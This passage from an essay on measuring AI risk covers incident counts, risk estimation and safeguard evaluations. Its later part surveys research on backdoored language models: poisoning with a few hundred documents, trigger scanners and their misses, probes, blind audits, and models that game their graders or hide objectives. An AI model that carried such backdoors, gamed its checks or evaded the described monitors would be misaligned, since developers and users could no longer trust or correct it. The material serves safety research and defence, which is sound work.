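Both trackers depend mainly on what journalists and others publish. TIME attributed part of the rise in incidents to greater media coverage, and Hoffmann suspects that dull cases such as integration harms are underrepresented. Editors' choices also affect the counts. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and at least 15 of them concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in the next *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that he noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The 148 incidents also included a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland, so a year's total can keep rising long after the year ends.

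Better reporting would help with this, and Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reports mandatory, with details of the AI system involved. But even complete reports wouldn't give a rate of harm. That requires dividing the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm, which nobody knows for most uses of AI. Santoro (2026) calls this the denominator problem in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. Without that number, a doubling of reported harms could reflect twice as much use.

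Self-driving cars are the exception, because companies and regulators know how far the cars drive. Suppose a fleet has 40 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 100 crashes in 50 million miles the next. The count rose by 150%, but the rate halved, from 4 crashes per million miles to 2. Aviation has used such rates for decades. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. That fall would be much harder to see in the raw number of deaths, because people now fly far more.

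Deepfakes have no denominator equivalent to the mile, because nobody records how many synthetic videos people make or how many others see them. In hiring, Santoro notes that almost all of the largest US companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. Health care has several possible denominators, and the choice between them greatly changes the injury rate. Suppose a hospital's AI contributes to 10 injuries in a year in which it produces 200,000 outputs, doctors act on 10,000 of its recommendations, and 4,000 patient visits involve it. The injury rate is 0.005% per output, 0.1% per decision or 0.25% per visit, and a vendor would presumably prefer the first because it is the lowest.

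Stanford HAI's report contains one figure with a denominator, the share of organizations reporting AI incidents in its survey with the consultancy McKinsey. That share was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's total rose by more than half. Among the organizations that reported incidents, though, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers business leaders, who may not hear about harm to outsiders, so it doesn't show that the rise in the database is misleading, but it does show how much the trend depends on what one counts.

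Defenders of harm counts reply that researchers should collect exposure data alongside harm data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the two separately for a precisely defined question, and illustrates the method with chatbots and self-harm. Separate estimates matter because total harm can grow while each use becomes safer, as in the fleet example. They also help in choosing a response. If harm is growing mainly because more people use a system, limits on deployment or access might work best, but if each use is becoming more dangerous, someone needs to find out why.

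This reply seems right, but it changes the position. A regulator that measures exposure as well as harm is estimating how likely harm is per use, which is most of what it needs to calculate risk.

### Causes, and the first case

A rate still doesn't show that AI caused the harm. The AI Incident Database includes a patient who had a stroke during a sinus operation in 2023, in which an AI-enabled navigation system allegedly played a part, but strokes can also happen in such operations without AI. The editors are right to ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, but a single case rarely settles that. Santoro points out that hospitals would need a controlled comparison with unassisted care, like the heart-drug trial. A comparison group would be hard to find for a chatbot that millions of people already use. Mengesha and colleagues add that a proper estimate should subtract any harm that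 AI prevents by replacing something worse. A robotaxi that crashes less often than human drivers would then have a negative score, even though its crashes still injure people.

Some harm that has happened doesn't appear as an incident. Hoffmann's examples include students who rely on AI too much and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. These harms accumulate gradually across many people, so there may be no single event for an editor to record. Someone who wants to count only realized harm should want to count these too, but would need population surveys or long-term studies.

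The hardest problem for this position is that no record of past harm can contain the first case of a new kind of disaster, which is the reason for counting hazards. Better reporting and exposure data can't change that. Even Mengesha and colleagues accept that individual incident reports can't capture some types or levels of harm. A later section covers the statistical question of how much a clean record can prove.

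Defenders can answer that disasters usually have smaller precursors, and that a good system would record these as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include near misses, and lists the discovery of new risks among the uses of reports. A hospital can learn from a near miss without anyone being injured. In February 2026, for example, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert reportedly prompted staff to give intravenous fluid to a dialysis patient, for whom it might have been dangerous, and a clinician stepped in.

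Counting near misses is a sensible amendment, but it abandons the rule of counting only harm that has happened, since the only reason to record the sepsis alert is the harm it might have done. It also brings back some of the judgement that harm counts were meant to avoid. In an early classification of 100 cases by the AI Incident Database, 41 involved actual harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear or unknown. A near miss is also still an event, so if a model could help someone make a pandemic virus but nobody has asked it to, there is no near miss to report.

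## The case for counting risk, with exposure and safeguards included

A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus gets the same entry in a list of hazards whether it is available to ten vetted scientists or to anyone with a laptop. On the third view, evaluations should count risk, so they should give the model far more weight if anyone can use it and its safeguards are weak.

### Why a test of the model is not enough

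In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Biology raises the same problem. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, such as how to keep cells alive, so a model that could never help such a person would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

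Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters. They also want evaluators to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. They and their colleagues had earlier judged that openly released models added little risk in automatically finding software flaws but a substantial amount in making fake intimate images. The judgement about software flaws predates models as capable as OpenAI's Astra, so estimates of marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

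The essay allows some exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), goes further, arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose. AI agents also weaken the phishing argument. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the context that a model asked only for the email would lack. But the damage still depends on who can use the agent and how well its targets defend themselves, so the essay's central claim seems right even if its title overstates it.

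### From hazard to risk in four steps

Engineers put figures on such judgements with probabilistic risk assessment, a method that gained prominence during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out a version for AI systems. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Assessors look for hazards. They go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge and its means of acting on the world, such as internet access. For each one, they ask what would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same.
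2. They trace a pathway from the hazard to a harm, one event at a time. For example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files that an AI assistant searches. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors also work backwards from possible harms, which can turn up pathways they would otherwise miss.
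3. They estimate how likely each event is, given that the one before it has happened, and combine the estimates. The result goes into one of nine bands, which run from odds of 1 in 10 or better down to less than 1 in a trillion.
4. They rate the severity of the harm from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic), using reference points for deaths, economic damage and other losses. A table then converts each pair of likelihood and severity ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

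For misuse, the third step has this simple form:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because an exact probability for something that has never happened would be falsely precise. Some of their other choices are deliberately cautious. A group of capabilities with several pathways to harm gets the rating of the worst one, so that many mild pathways can't lower the rating of a catastrophic one. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, they use the highest well-justified estimate. The final level is therefore a cautious rating rather than a best guess.

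### A worked example

Suppose a company's chatbot is capable of helping a criminal with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figures below are invented, and each successful criminal carries out one attack a year.

| Step | Figure | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Users who ask for help with ransomware in a year | 2,000 | 2,000 users |
| Share who get past the refusals and monitoring | 5% | 100 users |
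| Share of those who can then launch an attack that was beyond them before | 10% | 10 attacks |
| Share of attacks that get past the victim's defences | 20% | 2 successful attacks |
| Average damage per successful attack | €250,000 | €500,000 a year |

The first line of the table is exposure. The second line depends on the company's safeguards, and tests like Gray Swan's can help estimate it. The third is uplift, which trials with human participants try to measure. The fourth depends on people who may never have heard of the chatbot.

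Suppose the company is wrong about its safeguards, and 50% of these users get past them instead of 5%. The risk is then €5 million a year. If the true share is 0.5%, the risk is €50,000. A tenfold error in any one factor changes the answer tenfold, however carefully the company measured the others. Underestimating the share tenfold understates the risk by €4.5 million, while overestimating it tenfold overstates the risk by only €450,000.

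Some comparisons are much more reliable than the total. Without any refusals or monitoring, all 2,000 users would get help, and the risk would be €10 million a year. The safeguards therefore cut the risk by a factor of 20. That factor would be the same if the average damage were €25,000 or €2.5 million, since the damage appears in both totals. A company deciding whether a safeguard is worth having may therefore not need a good estimate of every step.

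### Results before and after safeguards

The €10 million and the €500,000 answer different questions. The larger figure shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, and the smaller one shows the risk while they work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish test results for both situations. The researchers work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their advice for each combination of results is roughly as follows:

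| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even for download | Possibly safe now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | Possibly safe on the company's own servers, with the weights well protected | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

FAR.AI illustrated this with four models from 2024. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These were mild enough that the models almost never refused them. FAR.AI then had a language model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those a weapon-maker might send, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

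OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice knowledge test, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Judged on knowledge alone, the two would have seemed about equally dangerous. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with 10–15% of the requests but scored only 45% on the knowledge test, a difference from o1 that would not have shown up if only refusals had been measured.

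The result is old, covers old models, and was always a demonstration. With 39 requests, GPT-4o's 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which still leaves a clear gap. The cut-offs matter more. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues' summary of the work, calls the limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance arbitrary. If 80% were an acceptable knowledge score, none of the four models would count as dangerously capable.

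Bowen and colleagues argue for testing both what a model can do and whether it refuses. A developer might object that refusals hardly matter if the model can't do anything dangerous, and that its knowledge hardly matters if it always refuses. They reply that a capable model's refusals may fail, and that weak refusals in a harmless model are an early sign of trouble when its successor is more capable. They acknowledge that this testing may require a company to build a version of its model that never refuses, which someone could steal.

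Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the technology blog rud.is, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company then revised its earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, although the new rating was no worse than "low". The discovery changed the estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards, but not what the models knew. Anyone who had seen only the rating with safeguards could not have told how much it depended on that classifier.

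In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

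### What 210 benchmarks measure

Most published safety tests don't supply the figures needed to estimate risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only predefined, known risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new forms of a known kind of failure, and only two looked for failures that nobody had anticipated.

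The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Under such a rate, a rude joke and a working recipe for nerve gas each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative, but a few coding errors would not explain such a large shortage of severity data.

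To show what exposure adds, the researchers tested how chatbots replied to American teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both had a failure rate of 12.5%, the share of replies below the standard for "good". But the researchers estimated that OpenAI's chatbot had 59% of the relevant use and Anthropic's had 3%. After they included exposure and the severity of the scenarios, the potential burden of harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model. This figure relies on rough proxies for use and does not estimate how many teenagers came to harm. Still, a regulator with time to investigate only one company would learn more from it than from the failure rates alone.

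They also converted a benchmark score into money. On one test, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time when someone tried to make it reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers assumed that 1% of queries were attempts to do this, that 0.2% of failures led to legal action, that a medium-sized platform handled 3.6 million queries a year, and that a successful claim cost $31,591. Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, which they report only as roughly $10,000. With damages of $2.9 million per claim, at the high end of their range, the total would be about 90 times larger. The benchmark score is probably the best-measured number in this calculation, but knowing it still leaves the total very uncertain.

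### Guesses multiplied by guesses

Critics can fairly say that many of these probabilities are guesses, and that multiplying them produces a figure that looks like a measurement. The most detailed attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), gives this criticism some support. It models nine kinds of cyberattack by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers first estimated these factors without AI, then estimated how they would change if attackers had an AI system with a given benchmark score.

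Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value without AI and gave a figure three times lower. The researchers used language models in place of experts for the other eight kinds of attack. When they compared the two groups on the ransomware case, the increase in risk predicted by the humans was in places more than ten times that predicted by the models.

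In two of the nine cases, current AI seemed to reduce the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages. A reader could not detect this from the final figures. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions.

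One reply is to publish ranges. In the invented ransomware example, suppose that each of the four factors other than the victims' defences could be ten times too high or too low. If all four were wrong by that much in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 10,000. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out, and under the usual statistical assumptions the likely range is about a hundredth to a hundred times the central figure, or €5,000 to €50 million a year. That range is very wide, but a decision-maker who sees it won't mistake €500,000 for a fact. The errors may not be independent, though. For example, a jailbreak that spreads on social media would raise both the number of people who try and the share who succeed.

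Another reply is that structured expert elicitation, in which several people estimate separately and then examine each other's reasons, is better than one person's hunch. The evidence is mixed. In Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters predicted what share of beginners would complete three laboratory tasks with help from AI. The median prediction was 27%, but only 5.2% did. Yet most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey had expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Forecasters have therefore underestimated how quickly test scores would rise and, at least once, overestimated practical help, so moving every estimate in the same direction would not correct their errors.

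Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned the laboratory results and saw each other's predictions, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Closer agreement doesn't make the estimates accurate, and nobody can check them yet, but the forecasters did respond to evidence.

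Data can also gradually replace a guess. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which combine an expert's starting estimate with new test results. Suppose the company gives its 5% guess about the safeguards the same weight as 1 success in 20 attempts. Testers then make 200 attempts and succeed 30 times. The new estimate is 31 successes in 220 attempts, or about 14%, which raises the estimated risk from €500,000 to about €1.4 million a year. The original guess now has little influence. The new estimate may still be too high, because professional testers may succeed more often than ordinary criminals.

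The strongest reply is that developers who avoid numbers still have to guess at the risk. A company that releases a model because it falls below a capability threshold has also judged the remaining risk acceptable. Murray and colleagues point out that thresholds don't measure risk, so they can't show how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Written estimates at least let a critic find the step that seems wrong. According to CSET, the European Union's code of practice now calls for developers of the relevant models to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify.

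### Exposure after release

A risk estimate describes one period and one set of conditions. Those conditions change if a chatbot gains ten times as many users or another company connects it to bank accounts. Criminals and defenders also adapt to each other, but the cyberattack models omit how defenders adapt. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore suggest that organizations decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major update or a newly discovered way around the safeguards. This works if the developer controls the model and can see how people use it.

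Safeguards reduce risk much less for models that anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model to stop refusing, and Bowen and colleagues found that versions of Meta's Llama 3 retrained this way refused far less while keeping their scores on the chemistry questions. The developer can't monitor private copies or recall them. In the ransomware example, the share of users who get past the safeguards could approach 100%, so the relevant figure would be the €10 million estimated before safeguards, or more if the download attracts more criminals. The experts' 0.4% figure for an epidemic doesn't apply here, because their safeguards included requiring the most advanced models to stay closed.

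Defences outside the model can still work after its release, which is a good reason to take Narayanan and Kapoor's advice seriously. A DNA supplier can screen an order whether the customer used a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook. An assessor can therefore give a downloadable model some credit for safeguards, but only for those its users can't remove.

A risk estimate leaves out any pathway that nobody has thought of. If the company in the example never considers that its chatbot might help with blackmail, its estimate will omit that risk, however large it is. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected load. But AI developers have far less evidence for choosing a margin than engineers, who can draw on long experience of how materials fail.

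## Can dormant dispositions be found by testing?

Harm counts, ordinary tests and risk estimates can all miss a disposition if nobody has yet encountered or thought of the condition that triggers it. The case for counting such hazards early therefore depends on how well the available methods can find them. In 2026 researchers tried several methods on models with planted backdoors.

### How a backdoor works

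A language model turns a prompt into probabilities for possible replies. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model as one that has learned two sets of these probabilities, and the trigger determines which set it uses. The model learns to switch between them through examples in its training data. Malware scanners can check the program code that comes with a model, but Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, treats backdoors in the weights as a separate and subtler problem. Microsoft says Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agent" work showed that conditional behaviour trained into a model could survive a range of standard safety training.

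A trigger can be a fixed phrase, a topic, a style of writing or a combination of conditions. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that argues for redistributing wealth only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. A tester who tried either condition alone would not see this behavior.

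The trigger also determines how often the behavior is likely to occur in use. If the trigger is a topic, users will sooner or later mention it by accident, so a popular model may receive prompts that mention it every day even if a test set of a few thousand prompts never includes it. A long random password almost never turns up by accident, and the danger comes from whoever knows it.

### Poisoned training data

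An outsider can plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means getting harmful examples into a developer's training data. In 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

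The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents did not reliably install it at any size. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text.

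This backdoor only made the models write gibberish after a certain phrase, which would be more of a nuisance than a danger. The team chose it because it is easy to measure. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code and bypassing safeguards, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. A real attacker would also need a backdoor that survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and would have to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic thinks was already the main obstacle. The study removes one reason for thinking that large models are safe from poisoning, but it is weak evidence about dangerous backdoors.

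Planting a backdoor can fail even for someone who controls the training. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One behaviour they tried to plant was a strongly negative tone when triggered. Their best attempts worked 71–85% of the time in four of the originals, but only 5% and 8% of the time in the other two, one of which was the largest. Success followed no clear pattern across model sizes or behaviours.

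### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which it released in February 2026, relies on three "signatures" of a backdoored model:

- **An unusual reaction to the trigger.** Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of a prompt influences the next word. When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its replies become much less varied.
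- **Leaked training examples.** With a suitable opening and no question, a backdoored model often reproduces the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough. In one very small model, a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

The scanner collects 510 samples of text from a model and picks out recurring strings. It ranks them by how strongly they produce the unusual reaction, then tries the top ten on ordinary prompts to see whether the replies change.

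Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. Of the backdoored models, 41 had learned to repeat one hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the clean models. In one case the scanner reconstructed a trigger that looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which was enough to detect the backdoor.

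The search requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. This is an advance on a rival method, which in the same tests detected the hostile-sentence models only when it was given full information about what to look for. But the final check on the six coding models measured only insecure code, so a tester who wasn't thinking about insecure code would have needed another way to notice that the replies had got worse. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

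Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger, and a later test showed that it can miss backdoors that have none. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran Microsoft's released code, unchanged, on 18 models poisoned across a whole type of task, with no special phrase to set off the behaviour. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of the clean models (0.14 against 0.17). It did catch both models in the test that had explicit triggers. The text it extracted from each of the 18 poisoned models contained fragments of the biased content, so someone who already suspected that bias could have noticed it.

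Triggers based on a topic may also leak less. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to abandon the user's request and quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then drew 512 samples from it without a prompt, each 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the quotation. This checked the scanner's premise on a single model with short samples, so it doesn't give a failure rate for the scanner, but it does suggest that sampling alone would reveal very little to a tester.

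Testers can instead start from a behaviour they fear, such as a model that stops refusing dangerous requests, and look for whatever causes it. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked every candidate by how often it produced the feared behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This shows that a tester could often recognize a trigger that is already on the list, which is much easier than finding one. Three automated methods that had to construct the trigger from scratch never succeeded. They tended to produce ordinary jailbreaks, which also make a model misbehave but are unrelated to the backdoor.

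Even the ranking can mislead. In one model that was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor, but they point out that a model whose output changes so easily is itself suspicious. Another of their backdoors made a model hostile whenever the conversation was about one famous person. Their list would not detect it, because no added word triggers it.

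Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the tester knows what the bad behaviour is, and they looked for triggers that carry meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Triggers are often broader than the people who planted them intended, which helps testers. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to drop its refusals when a prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden, and mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then had the same effect up to 97% of the time. A tester with a broad set of political prompts could have found that backdoor without guessing the right name. But a broader trigger also means that more users will set off the behaviour by accident.

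### Looking inside the model

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so many researchers want to examine a model's internal workings as well as its replies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, argues that safety training and adversarial testing do not reliably guard against failures such as a model only appearing to share its developers' aims.

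The simplest internal tool is a linear probe, which combines a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) into one score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. The researchers could build some of these probes from general examples that contained no hint of the trigger.

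Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such probes work only on prompts that activate the backdoor, which testers don't have in advance. This is a strong objection to using probes for testing before release, but a weaker one to using them to monitor a deployed model, where an attacker or an unlucky user supplies the trigger. A monitor using the probe could then block the reply even if nobody knew the backdoor existed. However, the probes' high scores come from models that researchers built for these experiments, and the compositional analysis concludes that neither probes nor Microsoft's scanner can certify a model as clean in general.

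Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector doesn't need the trigger. They train a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn the hidden one. They then give both models 518 groups of ten prompts, on subjects such as baking and bereavement, and look for groups on which the two still differ. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about Harry Potter stood out clearly, although they did not set off the backdoor. For each of the eight backdoored models the researchers tested, the groups related to its trigger ranked well above chance.

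The result is promising because the same 518 groups worked for every model. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and all the suspect models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method also can't identify a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. For two models with secret passwords that unlocked harmful answers, it instead showed that something was wrong with how they handled requests about bombs and cyberattacks. When the researchers tried to train a Harry Potter model to escape the detector, the backdoor stopped working reliably, but they tried this on only one backdoor. They warn that a clean result does not prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

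A sparse autoencoder is a more detailed tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each corresponds to something a person can understand. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of models in which the developers had planted harmless triggers that make the models switch from English to French or German.

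In the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers found features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other text almost perfectly, but many of these features did not control the behaviour. One identified the French trigger without error in the test, but activating it made the model switch to French only 1% of the time. Removing the trigger-related features in that part of the model did not stop the switch either. However, removing a set of features elsewhere in the model cut the rate of French replies to the trigger from 82% to 3%, and activating one of them produced French on 89% of prompts with no trigger. For German, removing features also suppressed the switch, but activating them almost never caused it.

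This matters for repairing a model as well as testing it, because a developer might find a feature that activates whenever the trigger appears, delete it, and leave the backdoor working. Antoun and colleagues also relied on knowing the trigger, since they chose features by comparing prompts with and without it. When they trained the autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know it, some features could still switch the model's language. But they concluded that tracing the path from the trigger to the behaviour still required examples of the trigger.

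An auditor who has the model from before the tampering is in a better position. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained an autoencoder on the differences between a small model's activations before and after someone planted a backdoor in it. The best feature was active only on samples with the trigger, but it was active on just 25% of them. The scoring rule largely explains this low figure. Kumar counted a feature as active on only its top 125 samples (5% of 2,500), and 500 samples contained the trigger, so 25% was the maximum possible. Someone who downloads a finished model may have no clean original to compare it with, which is a more serious limitation.

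### Audits by people who don't know the answer

Most of these results come from researchers who planted a backdoor and then tested their own tool on it. A blind audit is a harder test, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not.

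That is good evidence that a blind audit can work when the auditors have enough access. But the objective affected many kinds of ordinary answers, so it was probably easier to detect than a behaviour with one obscure trigger. The auditors also knew there was something to find, which real auditors usually don't.

A public contest in 2026 had less encouraging results. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three large models and a much smaller warm-up model, and challenged people to find them. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants had the full weights of each 671-billion-parameter model and could inspect the activations. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports, from the firm's update, that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three worked out both the trigger and the behaviour of the first large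 model, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the firm found that general mentions of pi often set it off too. The other backdoors were evidently narrower or stranger. One entrant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, reports making progress on some of the models by examining their weights after prompting had failed. Entrants were self-selected and had limited time and money, so a well-funded laboratory might do better. But they knew that each model had a backdoor and still did not find two of the three.

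### Whether released models have them

Three claims about dormant dispositions need separate evidence: that people can build them, that they arise unplanned, and that they are common in released models.

Hughes and colleagues' collection and the Jane Street contest leave little doubt that people can build dormant dispositions into AI models, although some attempts fail and much of the evidence concerns harmless behaviour.

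Some evidence suggests that harmful conditional behaviour can arise without anyone planning all of it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which nobody had trained them to do. When the training data contained insecure code only alongside a trigger, the wider misbehaviour appeared only with the trigger. The researchers had planted that trigger, so the experiment shows that a planted disposition can spread further than intended, but not that a trigger can arise by itself.

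A model that cheats on tests comes closer to an unplanned case. Haselhorst and colleagues examined one that had learned, during training on coding tasks, to fool the program that graded its work instead of solving the problem. Their detector ranked highest the group of prompts that revealed how an automatic grader works. They caution that nearly all of the model's later training concerned graded tasks, so the detector may have detected the subject of that training rather than a tendency to cheat. They also say that the model's makers had introduced the cheating tricks through synthetic documents, so the behaviour was not wholly unplanned.

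There is much less evidence on released models. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two ordinary Chinese models for censorship. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5, politically sensitive topics about China stood out more than any other group of topics. With an older DeepSeek model, the signal was much weaker. A comparison using Meta's Llama 2 showed no such effect, so the researchers attribute the result to Qwen's own later training. They do not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because their method can't detect intent. The two models were also chosen because people already suspected them of censorship, so the results can't show how common such behaviour is.

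Some developers have openly planted triggers in released models for research, as with Gaperon and Apertus. The Apertus training data included examples meant to make the model answer in German when given a trigger. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to do this reliably, perhaps because there were so few examples. Finding poisoned examples in a model's training data is therefore not enough to show that the model has a backdoor.

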